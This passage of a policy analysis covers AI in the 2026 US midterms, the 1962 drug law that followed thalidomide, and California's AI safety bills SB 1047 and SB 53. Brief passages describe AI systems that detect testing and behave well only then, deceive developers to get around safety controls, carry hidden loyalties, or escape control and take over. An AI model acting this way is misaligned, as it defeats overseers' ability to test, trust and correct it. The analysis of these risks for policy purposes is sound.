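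There are also reasons to doubt that AI will divide the parties as climate change did. Republican politicians disagree about AI, as Guthrie's kill switch shows, and most supporters of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so AI can evidently become a bigger political issue without dividing the parties further.

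If Kahan's theory applies to AI, the difference between the parties should be largest among people who know the most about AI. A pollster could test this by giving respondents a short quiz, as Bryson Gillette did in 2025, and comparing Democrats and Republicans with similar scores.

### What candidates campaigned on

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI was a small but new part of the campaign. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale found that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

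*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its public guidance to allies in almost half of the key races. Its favourite attack was that Republicans had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. Technology and AI came sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime. On the Republican side, a Trump-backed group attacked Democrats for their own links to data centres, and Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

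Campaigns mostly focused on harms that voters could already see in their electricity bills, as one would expect from the British and American message tests. Some candidates were exceptions and talked about catastrophe. In an advertisement in Montana, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called superintelligent AI "the existential crisis of our time" and wanted to ban it.

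Groups funded by the AI industry had expected to dominate the election. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes its decline. By mid-October it had spent only $28.4 million and reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had withdrawn a $25 million donation after staff protested.

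Leading the Future's largest known effort was the $8.2 million it spent against Alex Bores, a candidate for the House in New York. Bores lost, but the winner also endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group even gave $200,000 to support a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

Groups that wanted stronger rules were meanwhile raising more money. One announced $4 million in spending, and another gave $3 million to help Scott Wiener, a longtime supporter of AI safety laws. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) describes big wins for the safety groups on election night, while Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it had entered.

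### Whether AI decided any votes

The safety groups' success is weak evidence that AI as an issue won votes, because Democrats did so well that a group backing them could have succeeded with advertisements on almost any subject. Leading the Future's only competitive race was in South Carolina, one of several states that Democrats unexpectedly won. Hashim also favours stronger AI rules, but doesn't claim that AI decided the election, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

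Polls on voters' priorities support that judgement:

| Poll | Question | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding their vote (open answer) | Under 0.5%, including data centres |
| *New York Times*/Siena, battleground states, October | The same | Under 1%, including data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the US | 3% |

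In the national *Times* poll, 22% named the economy. AI still ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the battleground states, which Hashim and colleagues consider remarkable because it affected hardly anyone's vote in 2024. They also point out that a small group of single-issue voters, like those who vote on guns or abortion, can matter in a close race.

PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that on election day about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump.

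Some analysts think AI mattered more to the election result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests a less direct influence, with AI probably touching on issues that did decide votes, including the economy, corruption and the sense that the government serves the wealthy.

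If they are right, AI affected the election mainly through worries about money and power. A voter who is angry about tax breaks for data centres may think that technology companies have bought the government. That belief is closer to fear of concentrated power than to fear of extinction, though it is milder than expecting a few people to gain permanent control. Many voters who named democracy as their top issue may also have feared leaders taking too much power, with or without AI.

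Ballot measures are the clearest evidence of how people vote on AI itself, because party and personality matter less in them. Voters approved more than 30 measures to restrict data centres. These votes fit the Annenberg surveys, in which opposition to data centres grew while general expectations of AI stayed the same. A resident could vote for such a measure to protect the local water supply without thinking about rogue AI.

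A rise in fear of catastrophe can still affect lawmaking before it decides elections. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a strong law in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, although Trump would have to sign it or Congress override his veto. Public opinion can also change quickly when a danger stops being hypothetical. In a conversation that The Argument published about its poll on AI and extinction, one analyst recalled that before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls had shown that most Americans opposed ending it, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans. Another participant, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that AI would need a similar crisis to become a major issue for voters.

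## The American drug law of 1962: from anger at companies to safety rules

Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years attacking the prices and market power of American drug companies, but his bill had stalled. In July 1962 Americans learned that their country had narrowly avoided selling thalidomide, a sedative that had caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The news revived the bill, and by October Congress had unanimously passed a law that made companies prove new drugs were safe and effective. Congress had, however, dropped Kefauver's main proposals on patents and prices.

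### An inquiry into drug prices

Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, was the best-known critic of monopoly in the postwar United States. *A Faded Passion* (Scroop, 2007) describes his belief that a country whose economy belonged to a few companies could soon lose its political freedom too, with Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy as his examples. But by the 1950s most liberals had accepted big companies, and the historian Richard Hofstadter wrote that the public found monopoly policy "complex, difficult, and boring".

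Drug prices were easier to get angry about. Kefauver's Senate subcommittee began its hearings on them in December 1959 and heard about 150 witnesses over ten months. His staff would pick a well-known drug, compare its price with its production cost, and show that Americans paid more for it than people abroad. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) gives the example of Orinase, a diabetes tablet that cost one cent to make and sold for 14 cents. The company's president testified that the price reflected competition from other treatments, such as insulin. Patients could do little about such prices because doctors chose the drugs.

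Kefauver introduced his bill in 1961. It would have let rival companies make a patented drug after three years, instead of the usual 17, in return for an 8% licence fee. It would also have made companies prove that their drugs worked. Existing law required them to show only that the drugs were safe.

The industry replied that the bill threatened its existence, and bought magazine advertisements contrasting its success with the Soviet drug industry's record. The American Medical Association, which drug companies helped fund by advertising in its journal, argued that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug worked. Kefauver refused to give up any part of the bill and lost the Kennedy administration's support.

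### Thalidomide and the votes

Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the evidence for its safety was too weak and refused to approve it. But companies could freely give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing, and about 20,000 American patients took thalidomide.

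The *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962, while the bill was stuck. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former FDA employee's review of a history of the agency, explains that Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the details to help the bill. On 1 August Kennedy asked for tougher drug laws, and later that month he gave Kelsey a medal. He signed the new law on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

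The table compares the law with Kefauver's original bill:

| Provision | Original bill | 1962 law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must prove that a new drug works | Yes | Yes |
| Companies must report harmful side effects to the FDA | Yes | Yes |
| Advertisements to doctors must mention side effects | Yes | Yes |
| Labels must show a drug's generic name | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals can make a patented drug after three years | Yes | No |
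| Modified drugs get a patent only if they work better | Yes | No |

Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law to "national shock" over thalidomide, not to Kefauver's investigation. An FDA account also concludes that the law probably would not have passed without thalidomide.

The shock explains only part of what the law said. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so the rule that companies must prove a drug works wouldn't have kept it off the market, and Scroop points out that this rule was in Kefauver's bill before the scandal. Other parts of the law responded to thalidomide more directly. According to the newspaper report *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, senators added a power to require tests on animals before tests on people. The law also required researchers to inform patients when a drug was experimental and, in most cases, to get their consent.

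The investigation, the bill's sponsor and much of its text therefore came from distrust of companies, but the bill got the votes to pass because of thalidomide. Congress might have passed some safety law without Kefauver, though, since the FDA had helped to draft reforms and Kennedy had a bill of his own.

A generation earlier, in 1937, a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans. The following year Congress gave the FDA the power to check drugs for safety before sale, which the agency had already been asking for. In both cases, officials or politicians had a proposal ready when the disaster came.

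### What the critics of corporate power lost

On the day the Senate passed the bill, it rejected Kefauver's last attempt to bring down prices. He did win the rule on generic names, which made it easier for doctors to look for a cheaper version of a drug. But *Time* didn't expect prices to fall. It expected the law to hurt weaker companies and make little difference to the leading ones, whose standards were already high.

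*Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, describes the clinical trials the law required as rigorous but costly. The biggest drug companies can afford large trials more easily than smaller rivals can, so a law that began as an attack on those companies may have protected them from competition. In 1984 Congress made generic drugs easier to approve, but the same act extended patents to make up for time companies lost waiting for approval, which was the opposite of what Kefauver had wanted. LAist reports that Congress has held new hearings on rising drug prices in every decade since Kefauver's.

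The patent proposals were already failing before July, so thalidomide didn't cause these defeats. But it let Congress respond to public anger by passing only the parts of the bill about safety and effectiveness. People who support AI safety laws mainly because they fear the power of AI companies could get a similar result, a law that requires tests the largest companies can easily afford but does nothing to limit their power.

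### Why the law outlasted the scandal

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls. At first hardly anyone but a few experts notices it. An alarming event then makes the public notice the problem and feel confident of solving it. Enthusiasm drops as people learn what a solution would require, and eventually their attention moves to another problem.

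*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for this pattern in 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation or replacement of an agency. Welfare, for example, had between 7 and 11 changes in each decade before the 1960s, 35 in the 1960s, and 25 between 1970 and mid-1982. In the policy areas where the comparison was possible, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

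Reorganising an agency differs from enforcing a law, so this is only indirect evidence that rules last. But Peters and Hogwood also point out that people may abandon a reform if they discover its costs before it passes. By the time costs emerge later, an agency already exists, with staff and a budget, and it doesn't disappear when the public loses interest.

The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on the market, and the FDA spent decades checking whether they worked. By 1984, long after thalidomide had left the front pages, the agency had found 1,051 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

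The political scientist Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, argues that the FDA's power rests largely on its reputation. The public sees it as a protector, and drug companies fear it. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he calls Kelsey's refusal the "most vivid event" in building that reputation, which has since weakened. In 2000, 61% of Americans thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, after the FDA had been slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, only 36% did. The law survived that fall in trust, so its survival must also have depended on something other than the FDA's reputation.

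One likely reason is that the law put the burden of proof on companies. Under the 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) banned the sale of any new drug until the FDA had approved it, based on "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of whether it worked. The FDA is supposed to respond within 180 days, but if it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market.

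Because companies need the FDA's approval before they can sell a drug, they have a reason to want the agency well staffed. If Congress lost interest in drug safety and halved the FDA's staff, companies would wait longer for approval. If officials instead had to hunt for bad drugs already on sale, the same cut would mean they found fewer, which would please careless companies. In 1992 companies began paying fees to the FDA to fund faster reviews. *Asterisk* reports that even drug companies are concerned about recent staff cuts, in which the agency has lost an estimated 15% of its employees. But the fees have led people to suspect that the FDA serves the industry.

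Companies can benefit from strict rules in other ways too. Doctors know from FDA approval that a drug works, and a rival with a useless product can't get that approval. Clear standards also let companies know what evidence they need before they spend money on a trial. *Asterisk* compares the process to a toll road that is expensive but smooth.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik has studied why some American reforms survive and others unravel. He argues that a reform is more likely to last if it changes who holds power and leads people to invest in the new arrangements. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it abolished the agency that had controlled fares, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left Congress free to create new ones, which it did. Other researchers use the term "policy feedback" for the way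 existing policies shape later politics, and *Policy Feedback* is a book on the subject.

The drug law looks more like the airline reform. Companies set up departments to deal with the FDA and designed their research around its requirements, and neither change depended on voters remembering thalidomide.

### Delayed drugs

The main criticism of the law is that it keeps useful drugs from patients. Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives a year, but approval takes two years longer than necessary. About 2,000 people die because of the delay, and their families never find out that the drug would have saved them. If the FDA approves a drug that kills 100 people, however, everyone knows to blame the agency. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of Carpenter's work, argues that officials therefore tend to delay whenever a new product makes them uneasy.

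The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since the law passed. The law probably didn't cause the whole fall, which began before 1962 and happened in Britain too. But critics also complained of a "drug lag", in which Europeans got new medicines before Americans did.

In the 1980s, people with AIDS and cancer demanded faster access to treatment. The FDA let some patients with no alternatives take experimental drugs, and began to approve some drugs after fewer trials. The *Asterisk* reviewer agrees that long reviews have delayed treatments, but says the lag is gone and that the FDA has recently reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator. The FDA could loosen the rules without repealing them, which probably helped the law survive.

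A hastily passed law can also require the wrong tests. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1962 law "crisis-driven regulatory panic", partly because it relied on animal testing. Thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so the tests that Congress wanted could have missed the danger that had alarmed Congress.

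### Waiting for an AI disaster

Most Americans already favour independent checks on powerful AI before release, much as the FDA checks medicines. If public opinion alone doesn't get Congress to pass AI rules, their supporters might hope that a disaster like thalidomide will.

But societies could survive thalidomide and learn from it. Doctors traced the birth defects to a single drug, governments took it off the market, and Americans learned from what had happened in other countries. An AI system that escaped human control might spread to computers around the world, leaving no single product to withdraw, and in the worst case no one would survive to pass a law.

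Other AI disasters would be more like thalidomide. If a faulty medical AI system killed 500 patients, investigators could probably work out why. Nobody knows what proportion of possible first disasters would be of this kind, but if it were nine in ten, a government that waited for a disaster before acting would probably get its warning, while accepting a one-in-ten chance of acting too late.

A near miss might be enough to bring about safety rules. The United States largely escaped thalidomide, and *Part III* of the FDA's own history describes the disaster as "narrowly averted". But Americans could see what the drug had done to children elsewhere. The Hugging Face hack of 2026 horrified many people who heard about it, yet it left no such victims, and Congress hadn't passed a comparable law by the November elections.

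People may also disagree about what caused an AI disaster. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, its developer might blame the person who gave it instructions, and critics might blame the developer for releasing the agent. Until the dispute was settled, lawmakers wouldn't know whether better tests would have helped.

A law modelled on the 1962 one would need changes to work for AI. A drug company can test a tablet on a small group before millions of people take it, and being in a trial doesn't change how the drug works. An AI system might detect that it is being tested, behave well during the tests and behave badly afterwards. A rule that applied only before sale would also not cover a system that a company used internally, and the takeover scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* begins with such a system.

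The drug law offers a partial answer to the second problem, because it also covers what companies do before they sell a drug. They have to give the FDA the results of animal tests before they try the drug on people. An AI law could require evidence of safety before a company uses a powerful system for its own research. But Congress gave the new drug powers to an agency that had existed since 1906, and an AI law might have to create a new agency.

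Kefauver's experience is a good reason to prepare a bill early. Congress could act within 87 days because he had already finished his investigation and written much of the text. If lawmakers had started from nothing, public alarm might have faded before they agreed on what to require. An AI bill prepared in advance could likewise pass quickly after a disaster that people survived. But rules to prevent a disaster that nobody would survive have to pass while the danger is still hypothetical, even though voters give politicians little credit for prevention.

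## California's two attempts at a law against AI catastrophe

Kefauver's drug bill needed a disaster to pass, but California's legislature has twice passed a bill against AI catastrophe without one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024, although about six in ten Californians supported it even after reading arguments against it. A year later he signed the second, SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to publish safety plans and follow them but omits most of the first bill's stronger requirements. Some opponents of SB 1047 argued that it would leave AI in the hands of a few big companies. If they were right, a law meant to prevent AI catastrophe could increase the risk of concentrated power.

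### From a duty of care to a duty to publish

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The table compares their final texts, AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing to train | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
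| What counts as catastrophic | Mass casualties or, in most cases, $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent such harm, be able to shut the model down, pay for a yearly independent audit | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
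| Largest fine on developers | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, plus a new board to approve regulations | Attorney general, with no new board |

Both bills list similar ways AI could cause a disaster, including by helping to make biological weapons or by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. SB 53 adds AI that evades the control of its developer or user.

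The biggest difference is who decides what is too dangerous. SB 1047 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and a court could have judged whether the developer had taken enough care. SB 53 leaves that judgement to the company. Suppose one company promises in its framework never to release a model that could help someone design a virus, while another promises only to weigh the risks against the benefits. If both release such a model, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, so a careful company has a reason to promise less.

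The penalties also differ greatly. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company with the full set of duties. One of the late changes to SB 53 cut that limit from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Neither bill required companies to get state approval before releasing a model, the way drug companies need FDA approval before selling a drug.

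### How the wording of polls changed support

In 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 used polls that described the bill to voters very differently. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), commissioned by supporters, told people that companies would have to test their most powerful systems and add reasonable safeguards if the tests revealed a danger such as a shutdown of the power grid. It gave no arguments against the bill. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national poll, used nearly the same description. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) confirms that one of the bill's sponsors paid for the YouGov poll.

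The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, presented arguments from both sides: supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents said the bill would create red tape, drive companies out of California and hurt small developers most. AIPI wrote a later poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation.

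The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll that gave arguments only against SB 1047. Respondents to the *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) first read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, which is more than half as many as the state already had. They then read that the bill could fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars for failing to obey "state bureaucrats". According to The American Prospect, Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

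| Poll in 2024 | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | None against | 77% | not given |
| YouGov, September (national) | None against | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI, July | For and against | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | For and against | 62% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Only against | 28% | 46% |

Support was 15 to 19 points lower when people read both sides. Two other AIPI polls, both from August, found 65% and 70% in favour, so the effect may be smaller. The polls also used different samples, and nobody seems to have tested the wordings on random halves of one sample. The Chamber's poll is the hardest to interpret because its description of the bill was so misleading that the result doesn't show how people react to a fair case against it.

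The September poll by AIPI and Ball gives some idea of how support might hold up in a real campaign, because the same people answered several questions:

| What people had just read | For | Against | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description and one main argument from each side | 62% | 25% | 37 points |
| More arguments from each side | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
| Names of well-known supporters and opponents | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

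The lead more than halved, though part of the drop may come from the change in questions, from whether people supported the bill to which side they agreed with. Supporters stayed ahead even when people learned that Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House speaker, opposed the bill.

Supporters most often quoted YouGov's finding that 80% wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but that question had no "not sure" option. When AIPI offered one in July, 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, 79% wanted it signed, so the gap between the two polls comes mostly from the "not sure" option.

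### Why Newsom vetoed a popular bill

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this limit could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for large models even for basic uses, and said regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

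Newsom's first objection probably wasn't decisive, because it also applies to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations, and its revenue test limits the full duties to even fewer developers. But by the time he signed it, Newsom had received a report on frontier AI from experts he had appointed, which may have met his demand for evidence. The bill's lighter duties and smaller fines probably also helped.

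Organised opposition is another likely reason for the veto. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047, and *The American Prospect* reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked for a veto. Three of them had together received over $4 million during their careers from AI and software companies, AI investors and their employees. *Californians Want Controls on AI* (Lovely, 2024), an opinion piece by a journalist sympathetic to the bill, blames this pressure for the veto. Nobody outside Newsom's office can say how much the pressure mattered, and people can sincerely oppose a bill that their donors also oppose.

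The public put much less pressure on politicians. In AIPI's July poll, 47% said it would make no difference to their vote if their state representative supported SB 1047. Another 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person, but people can easily say this to a pollster about a bill they have just read about. Newsom couldn't run for governor again in any case, because California allows only two terms. The legislature could have overridden his veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but it hadn't overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

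Vetoing SB 1047 would spare companies that disliked it a yearly audit, without any immediate effect that voters who liked it would notice. That imbalance can defeat a bill with 60% support. In the month before the veto, Newsom did sign more than a dozen other AI bills, which he described as dealing with "specific, known risks".

### New York, the lawsuit and Congress

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, its original version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. It still keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that technology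 industry lobbying had also weakened SB 53. Illinois has since passed a law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The Hugging Face hack of 2026 exposed a weakness in SB 53. When nobody is hurt, a company has to report a model's behaviour in only two cases. The first is when it causes over $1 billion in damage, which meets the law's definition of a catastrophe. The second is when the model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A hack that hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage might not qualify. SB 1047 would have covered any critical failure of technical controls that raised the risk of catastrophic harm, even if it hurt nobody. The committee's analysis shows that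 lawmakers narrowed SB 53 at a late stage so that some kinds of incident count only if they cause harm. A reporting law that leaves out many near misses is much less useful, because near misses are some of the best warnings of a disaster.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless opened an investigation in August and sent OpenAI a subpoena in September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without enough safeguards, according to the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit also relies on the much older legal idea of public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).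 SB 53 leaves such older laws in force, so its $1 million limit doesn't cap what a company could owe under them.

Congress has meanwhile considered several plans to override state AI laws:

| Date | Plan | Effect on state laws | New federal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Part of a budget bill | Ten-year ban | None |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Three-year ban on laws about AI development | Requirements for the most advanced models |
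| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Narrower override | Published frameworks, independent audits and incident reports |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override | A duty of care and power to block unsafe models |

The House passed the first plan to override state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that voters in both parties opposed it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. Roll Call (2026) describes the second plan, a 269-page draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. They later turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which they had reworked over seven weeks, according to Capitol Releases. Stan (2026) covers the Senate draft in *Senate AI bill would let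 Washington block unsafe models*. Each plan offered more protection than the one before, which suggests that supporters of an override had to make more concessions to get it. By early December 2026 none had become law. If one does, SB 53 will, by its own terms, give way wherever the two conflict.

Some people who distrust big technology companies have defended the state laws against catastrophe. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) argues that the June draft would give companies such as OpenAI and Google more power. In the group's polls, 56% of likely voters in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk. Opposition to weakening laws on chatbots was slightly higher, at 58% and 71%. The group campaigns against the draft, and the wording of its poll questions may have raised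 these percentages.

Support for new state laws also remains high. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that 75% of Massachusetts voters supported a bill that would require major developers to create safety frameworks.

### Provisions that answer both fears

SB 53 doesn't treat concentrated power as a catastrophe. If Nathan Reeves used obedient robots to seize the White House without seriously hurting more than 50 people or doing $1 billion in damage, his coup wouldn't meet the law's definition. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which could include mass surveillance if Congress allowed it. But some provisions could still help against both risks:

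| Provision | Effect on the risk of catastrophe | Effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Outsiders can check whether a company keeps its promises | Companies reveal more about their plans for powerful AI |
| Reports on AI used inside a company | The state hears about dangers before release | Companies can't keep their strongest systems entirely secret |
| Incident reports | Officials can spot a pattern of failures | Companies find failures harder to hide |
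| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can reveal a danger | Staff can sometimes reveal a leader's abuse of AI |
| Public computing | Small, though it could help safety researchers | Universities and small companies depend less on large ones |
| Ability to shut a model down | Direct | Almost none |
| Breaking up large companies | Uncertain | Direct |

SB 53 includes the first five, and SB 1047 would have required the shutdown. Neither bill would have broken up a company.

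The reports on internal use matter because an AI takeover or a coup could begin with a system that no customer has seen. Large developers must normally send the state a summary of these risks every three months, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But the summaries are confidential, and incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. The public will get only an anonymized yearly overview, starting in 2027. The state therefore gains more power to check companies, but citizens don't gain much more power to check the companies or the state.

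SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is also narrow. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company's AI has a hidden loyalty to the chief executive. SB 53 protects her only if her job involves managing the risk of serious incidents and she is reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, though other California laws might protect her. SB 53 doesn't cover contractors, whereas SB 1047 did. In AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, 69% of voters wanted broad protection that included contractors, and 17% wanted narrow protection, which the legislature chose for SB 53.

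Public computing does the most to spread power, but SB 53 only sets up a group to design it, and even that depends on the legislature funding it. Public computing was one of the less popular parts of SB 1047. In AIPI's July poll, 54% supported it, compared with 73% for the ability to shut a model down. Few people opposed either, but 35% weren't sure about public computing, perhaps because they didn't see what it had to do with safety.

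### Could safety rules protect the biggest companies?

Someone who fears concentrated power has good reason to be wary of safety laws. Suppose tests, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, but a rival with $100 million would spend 20%. The rival might give up or sell itself to the larger company. The 1962 drug law may have had a similar effect.

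Openly released models sharpen the conflict. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can run the model without the developer's permission. That spreads power, but the developer can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep both their models and modified copies from causing a catastrophe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that developers of open models might find the requirements impossible to meet. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes a critic who called the bill "a play for regulatory capture" by big companies with closed models.

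A safety law can also give the state too much power. If companies needed a licence to release a model, a president could approve a loyal company's model in a week and delay a critic's for a year. Neither California bill created such a licence, but the Senate's power to block unsafe models could have the same effect. People with these worries may prefer antitrust action, which would limit companies' power without letting officials decide which models the public can use.

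Supporters of SB 1047 replied that it spared small companies. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* points out that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have had few or no new duties. This is more reassuring for a company that builds a tutoring app on somebody else's model than for one trying to overtake OpenAI, because the second company would have to follow the rules as soon as it became a serious competitor. But a company that can spend $100 million on training a model can usually afford to test it.

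Size thresholds can also exempt dangerous companies. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A start-up with $5 billion from investors but no sales could train the world's most powerful model and still be exempt from most of the law. SB 1047's threshold, which was based on training cost, would have covered that start-up. But if computing became ten times cheaper, a model that once cost $500 million to train would cost $50 million and no longer be covered, though it would be just as dangerous.

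The opposition of Google, Meta and OpenAI is also some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, since they would hardly have fought a law that protected them from competition. But it isn't conclusive, because a company can dislike a rule and still suffer less from it than its rivals do. Drug companies also fought the 1962 law, and the largest of them did well under it.

The reply about open models is weaker. The supporters' guide says that developers could still release a model openly if they tested it and reasonably concluded that it was safe enough. That would allow most open models, but perhaps not the most capable ones, if users could easily remove the safeguards. The two aims would then conflict, because releasing the model would help both people who want to compete with large companies and people who want to build weapons.

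SB 53 mostly avoids this conflict by requiring less. According to its text, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the rules add little cost for them, and smaller developers have fewer duties. But for the same reason, it may not make the leading companies much safer. A stronger law could limit the state's power in other ways, such as independent testers, deadlines for decisions, published reasons and a right to appeal to a court. Those safeguards would make it harder for a president to punish a critic, but would do little for a small company that couldn't afford the tests. Public funding for testing could help such companies.

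Antitrust action and safety rules can also work together. Breaking up a dominant company would reduce its power, but the new companies might race each other and take more risks, so they would still need safety rules.

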